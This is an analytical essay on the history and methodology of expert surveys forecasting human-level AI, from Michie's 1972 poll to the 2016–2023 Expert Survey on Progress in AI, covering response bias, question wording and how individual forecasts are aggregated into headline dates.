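AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, but archives have since shown that he did. Powell (2023) reports in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that Michie organised a meeting in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. He gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, and later distributed it to the 67 scientists.

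Powell also found that Michie had mostly invited friends and established AI researchers to the meeting. If he chose people for the poll in the same way, they were probably more hopeful than computer scientists in general. Michie himself thought that complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off. He treated how much longer such systems would take to reach near-human ability as a separate question.

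The poll asked how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for more than 50 years. He took them from a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, a 1973 conference paper by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute. These researchers also ran a Delphi study of AI experts, but asked them when particular products would appear. The researchers themselves described machines as "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

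Michie wrote of 67 scientists, but *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives 63 respondents. Four people probably skipped the question. Participants could apparently leave blanks, since Michie referred to "those replying" to a different question in the poll. With 63 answers, the three groups would contain about 17, 20 and 26 people, and the largest would be 41%, one point below Muehlhauser's figure. The missing answers matter little. If all four people had said 20 years or less, that group's share would have risen from 27% to 31%, and if they had all said more than 50 years, that group's share would have risen from 41% to 45%.

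It matters much more what people meant when they chose "50 years". Muehlhauser treats this answer as a range from 20 to 50 years, while AI Impacts treats it as a single point. Grace observes that there seem to have been only five options, so people who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The three interpretations give quite different results:

| Meaning of "50 years" | Share expecting to wait 50 years or more | Median wait |
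|---|---|---|
| About 50 years | 73% | 50 years |
| The option closest to the person's own estimate | Between 41% and 73% | 35–50 years |
| More than 20 and up to 50 years | About 41%, plus anyone who meant exactly 50 | 20–50 years |

Powell describes the original questionnaire as using a scale from five to fifty years. That sounds more like a row of points than a set of ranges, so respondents who expected a date between 20 and 50 years away probably chose whichever point was closer to their estimate. It is therefore unsafe to say that most expected to wait at least 50 years. Under either reading, though, about three quarters chose something later than 20 years, so AI Impacts goes too far when it writes that almost all of them expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years.

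In Michie's 1972 poll, only 27% of the answers fit a forecast of human-level AI within twenty years. This contradicts the familiar story that most researchers expected it that soon, at least for 1972. The 73% who gave a later date would pass a 70% threshold for consensus but not a 75% one. Michie did not ask for probabilities, so we can't tell how confident the respondents were.

Grace also uses the poll to argue against the idea that experts have always said human-level AI was twenty years away. A median of 50 years would be longer than in almost all later surveys, where 30 to 40 years was typical. AI Impacts cautions that this comparison is less informative because the poll offered no options between 20 and 50 years. The poll also weakens the argument that early failures are a reason to discount today's forecasts, since only about a quarter of Michie's respondents had turned out to be wrong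 by the end of 1992.

Some scientists were still much more optimistic in 1972. That year, the applied mathematician James Lighthill spent two months reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) mentions letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill quoted these as examples of wild predictions, without naming the scientists or saying how many there were. He also wrote that most AI workers expected less than the public had been told to expect. This fits the poll, in which the optimists were a substantial minority.

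The poll also gives some evidence that many researchers saw a serious risk from AI by 1972. Michie asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### From 1973 to 2005

Historians disagree about how the field fared after the *Lighthill Report*. Some say an "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest, began around 1973, when the American military research agency DARPA reduced its support and the British government prepared to do the same. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But the histories Muehlhauser read all seemed to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of promising it.

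Researchers also published very few dates for human-level AI. The MIRI collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three estimated the human brain's computing power and projected when computers would match it. The collection contains many more forecasts from later years.

Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. One of the first successes, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Crevier remembered thinking then that broad artificial intelligence might still be many years away, but that systems with a specialist's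 skill at one task were suddenly within reach.

A 1982 article in *Fortune* was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. A later reader could easily mistake it for evidence of excitement about human-level AI, because it opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. The article concluded that raising computer thought above the "idiot level" would take several breakthroughs and many more years. In it, Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, warned that "romantic expectations" would end in disappointment, as they had before.

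AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, said that researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years were deeply uneasy. They worried that expectations were too high and would lead to disaster for AI. His remark suggests that newcomers may have been more hopeful, and a panel of senior scientists could not speak for them. Researchers who remembered the 1960s also had a new reason to sound cautious in public, whatever they privately expected. Quotations from this period may therefore overstate the field's scepticism, just as those from the 1960s may overstate its optimism.

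Between Michie's survey in 1972 and one in 2005, no known survey asked experts when human-level AI would arrive. Michie tried to continue his work on the social effects of machine intelligence, seeking £4,000 for a two-year study and planning further meetings for 1974, 1975 and 1976. According to Powell, the meetings failed for lack of money and participants, and other researchers showed little interest. The gap may therefore mean only that few people wanted to organise or fund such work.

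The lack of published forecasts is slightly more informative, because people who expected human-level AI soon had been willing to say so in the 1960s. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we start with even odds that most researchers in 1985 expected it within twenty years. The chance of finding as few forecasts as we have might be 20% if they did and 80% if they didn't. The lack of forecasts would then make the odds 4 to 1 against such a majority. But if embarrassment about earlier predictions kept many believers quiet, the 20% might be 50%, and the odds would be only 1.6 to 1. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on why researchers stopped giving dates.

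Even a strong argument of this kind would not show that researchers thought human-level AI was far away.

### Verdicts for 1960, 1972 and 1985

The table grades three claims about AI researchers at each date, using a threshold of 75% for a consensus.

| Claim | 1960 | 1972 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some prominent researchers expected human-level AI within about 20 years | Very likely | Very likely | Unclear |
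| There was a consensus that it would arrive within about 20 years | Possible among the founders, unproven for the field | Almost certainly false | Very unlikely |
| There was a consensus that it would take more than 50 years | Unlikely | Probably false | Unknown |

The evidence for 1960 is too thin to establish a consensus even among the founders. Powell lists ten official participants in the Dartmouth workshop, and Muehlhauser counts Shannon as another. The quotations and recollections suggest that three of these eleven (Simon, Minsky and McCarthy) were optimists and that Shannon was a doubter. They don't cover the other seven, except that Minsky's remark about Simon's colleagues probably included Allen Newell. Between 3 and 10 of the 11 could therefore have been optimists. Lighthill found that people who had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 remembered having high hopes, so optimism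 was probably common. But he did not report what dates they had in mind, and they were looking back after a disappointing decade.

The conclusions for 1972 are firmer, although Michie's sample was small and he may have chosen unusually hopeful people. If he did, fewer than 27% of the whole field expected human-level AI within twenty years, and more than 42% expected it to take over 50. A consensus on an early date would then be even less plausible. The share expecting a wait of over 50 years is unlikely to have reached 75%, but the poll doesn't rule it out.

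The evidence against a consensus in 1985 on an early date for human-level AI comes from the histories, the warnings from senior researchers and the scarcity of forecasts. None of this shows how long researchers expected to wait. There is no more survey evidence that AI experts in the 1980s thought human-level AI was a century away than that they thought it was twenty years away.

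## How surveys of AI researchers are designed, and how wording changes the answers

Nobody surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI in 1985, but AI Impacts and its collaborators ran a large survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is much better evidence than a list of quotations because the organisers chose whom to ask before they knew anyone's views. However, most of the people they asked did not reply, and those who did gave very different dates depending on how the question was worded.

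### Who receives an invitation

In 2016 and 2022, the organisers drew their lists of researchers from recent papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In 2022 they contacted only a random half of the researchers, because another team was surveying the rest. For 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them, though 1,607 of the addresses didn't work.

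| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21.5% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

An "AI researcher" in this survey is therefore anyone with a recent paper at one of these venues. Many are early in their careers, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. The survey leaves out company researchers who don't publish.

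The choice of venues seems to have made little difference to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues, and the two groups' 50% dates for HLMI were about three months apart. For FAOL the gap was about six years, which is still small for a forecast almost a century ahead.

### What a respondent sees

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed researchers in October 2023 about "the future of AI progress". It kept the description vague so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their opinions. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and AI Impacts offered participants $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. It had first tested the payment on two random groups of 1,003 people, offering money to only one. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so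 AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders.

The survey software then chose each person's questions at random, giving some people the question about HLMI and others the one about FAOL. It also assigned each person one of two forms for every question about dates. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents enter the number of years within which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-years form, they enter the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last figure is 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier round that the organisers kept so that the rounds would match.

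The questions barely changed between rounds. In the introduction to the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told respondents that many questions involve great uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses". For the HLMI question, it told them to consider every task except those for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

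People assigned to FAOL answer more questions. They get the same advice about juries and feasibility, then say when four occupations will become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and say when that will happen. Finally, they say when every occupation will be automatable. They are not told to assume that science continues undisturbed.

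### Who answers

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who were asked but did not answer. If 15% of the people contacted respond, and half of those respondents hold some view, the share of all those contacted who hold it could in principle be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondents hold it, to 92.5%, if all of them do.

Nobody expects a bias that extreme, but a moderate one would still matter. Suppose respondents were evenly split between people who expected HLMI before 2047 and people who expected it later, and the second group were only 60% as likely to reply as the first. Then 62.5% of everyone contacted would have expected it later.

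In 2023 the organisers looked for signs of bias by comparing public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

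Such differences distort the results only if the groups also hold different views. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between the date a person gave for HLMI and their citations or time in the field. But each comparison used only about 200 people, split into four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years. The shortage of industry researchers is more troubling, because some of them see new systems before anyone else.

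*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the differences between respondents and non-respondents in 2016 as small, but some weren't. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Women made up 10% of non-respondents and 5% of respondents. Neither citations nor seniority predicted respondents' HLMI dates that year, so these gaps may have had little effect on the results.

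Comparing groups in this way can show that too few senior people replied, but not whether the senior people who replied think like those who didn't. If researchers who find the subject silly delete the invitation, regardless of their age, employer or country, the sample could match the field on every measured characteristic and still be badly biased.

Another common check is to compare early answers with late ones. People who reply only after the fourth reminder almost didn't reply, so they may resemble the people who never did. If the first replies had a median date of 2045 and the last had 2060, we should suspect that the people who never replied expected something later still. Agreement between early and late replies would be reassuring, but someone who needs four reminders may just be busy, while someone who ignores all of them may be hostile. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison.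 It would be a useful addition because it compares opinions directly, not just careers and demographics.

### What the critics say

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. This could happen if people who worry about AI are keener to answer questions about its future. They may also expect advanced AI sooner, which would bias the survey's timelines too.

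The organisers' main defence is that few respondents were enthusiasts. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10.3% had thought that much about the social effects of machines smarter than people. These figures rule out a sample made up mostly of people with a cause, but they are weaker evidence against a milder bias, partly because "a great deal" was the top of a five-point scale. In 2016, when 8% chose that answer about HLMI, another 31% said they had thought about it "a lot". We also don't know how the non-respondents would have answered.

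The vague invitation also helps, but less than it might seem to, because the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could have found out what it was about. The payment may be the better safeguard, since it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

Some critics have misread the response rate of a much-quoted question about human extinction, which the organisers of the 2022 survey put to only a random part of their sample. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objected that the rate was 4%, a figure that apparently comes from dividing the 162 people who answered by the 4,271 people contacted. Most of those who didn't answer never saw the question, so they can't have declined it. The same calculation would give the 2023 question about FAOL a response rate of 4%, although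 people who saw a question in that survey nearly always answered it.

Asking fewer people makes a result less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 8 percentage points. But random assignment doesn't add to non-response bias, which depends on who agreed to take the survey.

People who quit a survey partway through can also bias its results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. This response is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished, but the timeline questions that year were in the first of seven parts, so people who quit halfway had probably already answered them.

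A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post announcing the 2023 results, pointed out that non-response may ruin an estimate of what the whole field thinks but distorts comparisons between questions less. If the sample leans towards early dates, it probably does so for both HLMI and FAOL. Non-response is therefore a reason to doubt that the field's date for HLMI was 2047, but it can't easily explain why two randomly assigned groups from the same sample gave dates 69 years apart.

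### Where respondents studied

The most striking difference between groups of respondents is geographical. In 2016, the combined forecast of researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). The organisers used where people took their first degree as a stand-in for their country of origin, and many of those who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by the time of the survey.

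The gap between the two groups depended on the milestone. Both expected automated truck driving in a little over 10 years, but the Asian graduates expected full automation of labour in 104 years and the North American graduates in 169. They disagreed mostly about the distant future, where there is less evidence to constrain forecasts.

Graduates of Asian universities gave significantly earlier HLMI dates than North American graduates in all three rounds. In 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined. This gap isn't directly comparable to the 44-year gap between Asian and North American graduates in 2016, because the 2023 comparison group also includes Europeans, whose 2016 date fell between those of the other two groups.

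A survey's headline date therefore depends on where its respondents come from. As a rough guide, we can average the 2016 dates. A sample with 70% North American and 30% Asian graduates would give HLMI about 61 years, and one with the proportions reversed would give about 43. That is a difference of 18 years without anyone holding a different opinion. (Combining whole forecasts would give somewhat different figures.)

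People living in Asia responded to the 2023 survey at a lower rate, but this probably had little effect on its results. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region had studied in Asia. Raising that share to 46% to compensate would make the headline date less than a year earlier. Regional differences in forecasts matter more when comparing surveys. The most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom were often American, so their dates may have been later than those of a more international group. Similarly, histories built on quotations from British and American scientists provide little evidence of what researchers in Beijing or Tokyo expected.

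### Years or probabilities

A survey can ask for the same forecast as "In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?" or "How likely is HLMI within 20 years?" Someone who answers "20 years" to the first should answer "50%" to the second, but in the 2023 survey the two wordings produced different forecasts. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040. For those who were given years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

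The software assigned the forms at random, with more than 800 people in each group, so differences between the people in each group can't explain the gap. The gap is also larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. The fixed-years form produced later dates in all three rounds. In 2016, people given fixed probabilities predicted waits roughly 30% shorter than those given fixed years, after adjusting for region, seniority, citations and gender.

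Psychologists who study forecasting had noticed this effect before, but according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* their work gives no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. The organisers therefore give both equal weight. That is a reasonable compromise, but the headline date partly reflects their decision to split the sample in half. If they had used only one form, the date would have been 2040 or 2057.

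Wording can have much larger effects on people with less expertise. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, describes a 2023 study that asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues mention the same study and suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers and know the subject. That seems likely, but a factor of two in the HLMI question is still a large effect.

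### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, and it appeared in every round:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were only 10 years apart, while those for a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

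The organisers have been open about this, but the HLMI date gets most of the attention, and few people who quote it include their warning. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported an HLMI date of 2059, later recalculated as 2060, and said that it "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. AI Impacts likewise warned that the date was probably too early to serve as an overall estimate from the survey.

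Perhaps respondents had different milestones in mind. "Task" may suggest something short and self-contained, such as translating a page, whereas a job also involves noticing what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility. Grace and colleagues suggest two other misreadings. Respondents may have considered physical work only when the question was about occupations, or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

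Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters. This difference can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but FAOL only about 15%, if we draw a straight line between its 10% and 50% dates. For disruption alone to account for that, they would have to believe there was about a 70% chance of a disaster that stopped progress before 2047.

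The questions about particular occupations are a more promising explanation. Just before the FAOL question, people pick one of the hardest jobs to automate and put a date on it, so they can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents often picked work close to their own. The most common category in 2023 was computing and mathematics, followed by science. People who get the HLMI question have no such example in mind and may picture a single invention that can do everything.

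Thinking about jobs one at a time can also make automating all of them seem less likely. Suppose a researcher gives each of five difficult occupations a 50% chance of being automatable by 2050. If one breakthrough would automate all five, the chance that all five are automatable by then is also 50%. If each needs its own breakthrough and these are independent, the chance is about 3%. A list of occupations may encourage respondents to imagine separate breakthroughs.

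Naming the hardest job can't fully explain the difference, however. In 2023 the combined forecasts for automating the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the one for HLMI, although each is only one occupation and respondents gave those forecasts before naming the hardest job. That result fits better with the idea that people think differently about occupations and tasks, even when the definitions connect them.

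In the existing survey, the definition, the list of occupations and the assumption about disruption all change together. The organisers could separate these explanations by asking some people about FAOL without the preceding occupations, and others about HLMI after the same list. If the list was responsible, the first group's dates would move earlier and the second group's later.

### Do researchers have a settled view?

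Another explanation is that many respondents had no date in mind and made one up. If researchers had a settled forecast for human-level AI, it shouldn't move by 17 years when they give percentages instead of years, or by 69 years when they are asked about jobs instead of tasks.

Other evidence also suggests that respondents were not reporting settled views. The survey covered many subjects in about 15 minutes, which left little time to analyze any one question. In 2016, the median answers about FAOL were exactly 50, 100 and 200 years, which look more like round guesses than calculations. About 7% of participants in 2023 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, as if something could have a 40% chance of happening within 10 years but only 30% within 20. And in 2016 the Asian graduates expected AI researchers to become automatable in 109 years but all occupations in 104, which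 is impossible, since AI research is an occupation. That group was small, and some people may have skipped one of the questions, but people with settled views should not give answers in that order.

Stable results wouldn't disprove this explanation, because if thousands of people guess at random in response to the same words, the average of their guesses will be stable too. The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but that doesn't by itself show that respondents had a firm opinion.

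The answers show patterns that are hard to explain as pure guesses. Graduates of Asian universities gave earlier HLMI dates in all three rounds, and respondents put truck driving a decade away but surgery several decades away. The answers also changed in response to events. After the release of ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress, the HLMI date in the 2023 survey was much earlier than in 2022. Even the fixed-years form, which gives later dates, produced a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

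Another set of questions gave a result close to the HLMI date. The organisers asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same pace. Grace and colleagues report a median of 19 years by this method, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. They point out that one area reaching human level is very different from machines doing everything, so the result only weakly supports the earlier date.

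I think the answers still have some value. Most respondents probably had real opinions about which things were harder and whether progress was speeding up, but only a vague idea of how many years any of it would take. Similarly, a person may know that Lisbon is further from Paris than Brussels is without knowing either distance.

How we should describe "what researchers believed" depends on which explanation is right. If they saw HLMI and FAOL as different milestones, both dates reflect real beliefs, and the only mistake is to quote one without its definition. If the list of occupations changed their minds, their belief depended on how much they had thought about the question. The later date might then be closer to their considered view, though dwelling on the hardest cases can also mislead people. If they made up the dates on the spot, "believed" is too strong, and it is more accurate to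 say they guessed 2047 when asked.

Since we can't tell which explanation is right, it is safest to rely on claims that hold for every wording of the question. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave both milestones at least a 10% chance by 2037. They did not reach 50% for either milestone before 2040, even with the form of the HLMI question that produces earlier answers. We can therefore say that AI researchers, as a group, took the possibility of human-level AI within fifteen years seriously but did not think it more likely than not. The claim that "AI researchers expected human-level AI by 2047" is less safe because it is true for only one wording.

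Most other surveys used only one wording, so nobody can check how much it affected their results. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years that matched fixed probabilities, the form that gives earlier dates. If wording affected their respondents as much as it did those in 2016, asking for the probabilities at fixed years instead would have moved their overall median from 2040 to about 2050.

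## How many individual forecasts are combined into one date

Survey organisers have to combine hundreds of separate answers into a result they can report, and how they do this can move the headline date by decades. For example, PYMNTS covered the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. That year comes from a calculation on 1,714 people's answers to HLMI questions that didn't ask about 2047, and other reasonable calculations give other years.

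### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of numbers, each consisting of a number of years *t* and the probability *p* that the milestone arrives within that time. Because the survey uses two forms of the question, the answers often refer to different years. Someone who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years hasn't said anything about 24. The organisers therefore fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, which lets them read off a probability for any year. They use a gamma distribution:

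F(t) = [1 ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years of the survey, and *x* stands for each moment between the survey and *t*. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the number of years needed to reach any given probability. The shape *k* determines how the yearly chance of arrival changes for a milestone that hasn't yet arrived. If *k* is 1, that chance stays constant, and if *k* is larger, it starts near zero and rises. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

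For each person, the software looks for the *k* and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

In 2023, the median answers about HLMI from people asked to give a number of years were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person gave exactly those answers, a curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years would fit them well, since it gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

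The organisers then average everyone's curves. If there are N people and Fⱼ is the curve of person *j*, the combined forecast is:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N

The headline date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, it did so after 24 years for HLMI (2047) and after 93 years for FAOL (2116). A(t) is also the probability you would assign if you adopted the forecast of a randomly chosen respondent without knowing who it was.

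Some answers need interpretation before they can be combined. Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from answers that were clearly calendar years, such as "2033". They recorded "never" as 100 million years, and report that the exact number didn't affect their analysis.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The sum of squares barely penalises this ten-point error, even though it reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski tried a penalty that gives such errors more weight, and then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that match all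 three answers exactly. Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Gamma curves also have to reach 100% eventually. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) points out that they therefore cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive. This makes the far end of a combined curve depend heavily on the choice of formula.

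### Mean or median

Suppose three experts put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 90%, 30% and 5%. The mean is about 42% and the median is 30%. To get a headline year we need the rest of their forecasts, so suppose also that each expert thinks human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does (a gamma curve with *k* = 1).

| | Chance within 20 years | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
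|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Second expert | 30% | 13 | 39 | 90 |
| Third expert | 5% | 87 | 270 | 628 |
| Mean of the three curves | 42% | 6 | 33 | 214 |
| Median of the three curves | 30% | 13 | 39 | 90 |

If the experts answered at the start of 2027, the mean would give a headline date of 2059 and the median 2065. The median matches the second expert's forecast because that expert is in the middle for every year. In a real survey, different people may be in the middle for different years.

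The mean curve takes 208 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 12 years for the first expert and 78 for the second. Only the third expert's curve is wider. The mean curve rises early because the first expert expects human-level AI soon, but it can't get close to 100% until the third expert's curve does. An averaged curve includes both the disagreement between people and each person's uncertainty, so it is usually wider than most of the individual curves.

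The pattern is similar in the 2023 answers, where taking the median gives a date a few years later than the published method of averaging people's curves. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, but the average of their curves reached 50% at 34 years. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the average of their curves reached 50% at 17 years.

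If the years themselves were averaged, a few extreme answers would largely determine the result. In the example, the average of 6, 39 and 270 years is 105 years. In the real survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Three answers of "never" among roughly 380 people, each recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce a mean that large.

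The mean of the probabilities has almost the opposite problem, because it barely responds to differences between very small probabilities. If the third expert's chance fell from 5% to 0.1%, the mean would only fall from 42% to 40%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the root. In this case it would fall from 37% to 14%. Adamczewski finds this method appealing in theory but couldn't use it, because a single answer of 0% makes the result 0% regardless of the other answers. Answers of 0% were so common that the median chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%.

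Adamczewski uses the median rather than the mean, though he has very little confidence that it is better. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether we take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He suspects that this is a theorem. It holds for an odd number of steadily rising curves because the median probability in a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the people have reached 50% by then, which is also exactly when the median date for 50% has arrived.

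Whether the mean or the median is better depends on what the date is for. A reader who wants a forecast and doesn't know which expert to trust has a good reason to use the mean, since it gives weight to everyone's view. The median is better suited to a claim about what a typical researcher believed. It would stay at 30% even if the first expert's chance fell from 90% to 31%.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

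Adamczewski changed the analysis of the 2023 data in four ways. He used the flexible curves, took the median instead of the mean, pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, and showed the range of individual forecasts around the combined one. The flexible curves are his own commercial product and their full details are secret, but he published the fitted curves and the rest of his code so others could check the results.

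| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A recalculation using the published method gives 2110 for full automation of labor (FAOL), slightly earlier than the official 2116. The date of 2843 isn't worth taking seriously, because it is centuries later than anything most respondents considered and depends on the tail of the gamma distribution.

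Adamczewski judges that the flexible curves hardly change the numbers and that using the median changes them a lot. To roughly separate the effect of the median from that of pooling, we can join the published dates with straight lines and average the HLMI and FAOL curves. The averaged curve reaches 20% in the mid-2030s, 50% around 2080 and 80% well after 2110. Pooling therefore accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Switching to the median mainly narrows the curve, moving the 20% date later and the 80% date much earlier. The resulting 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either milestone, so averaging the two published curves could not have produced it.

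He is most confident about showing the range of opinion. For each year, he ranks respondents by the probability they give and removes the lowest and highest quarters, which leaves the middle half. For 2048, the middle half ranges from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 it ranges from 25% to 100%. The median forecast of 20% by 2048 doesn't show that most of the field shares a cautious view, because a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

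Adamczewski suggests giving two dates instead of one: experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This shows the uncertainty much more clearly than the single date 2073 does. It still leaves out how much the experts disagree, so his longer version adds the range covering the middle half of their forecasts.

### Should HLMI and FAOL share a date?

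The main objection to pooling is that HLMI and FAOL are different milestones, and no respondent gave a forecast for a mixture of them. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 isn't a date for either. Pooling also overstates how much they would disagree about a single question, because part of the range from 1% to 60% comes from asking different people different questions.

Adamczewski replies that the published dates already pool answers to different questions. The 2047 date combines answers to the two forms of the HLMI question, which gave dates 17 years apart. Anyone who refuses to combine answers that depend on wording would have to report four separate dates. He also thinks HLMI and FAOL should in principle get the same forecast.

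He also argues that readers will remember one number whatever the organisers publish, and that if there are two, they can choose the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishing the dates separately has in practice meant publicising the earlier HLMI date.

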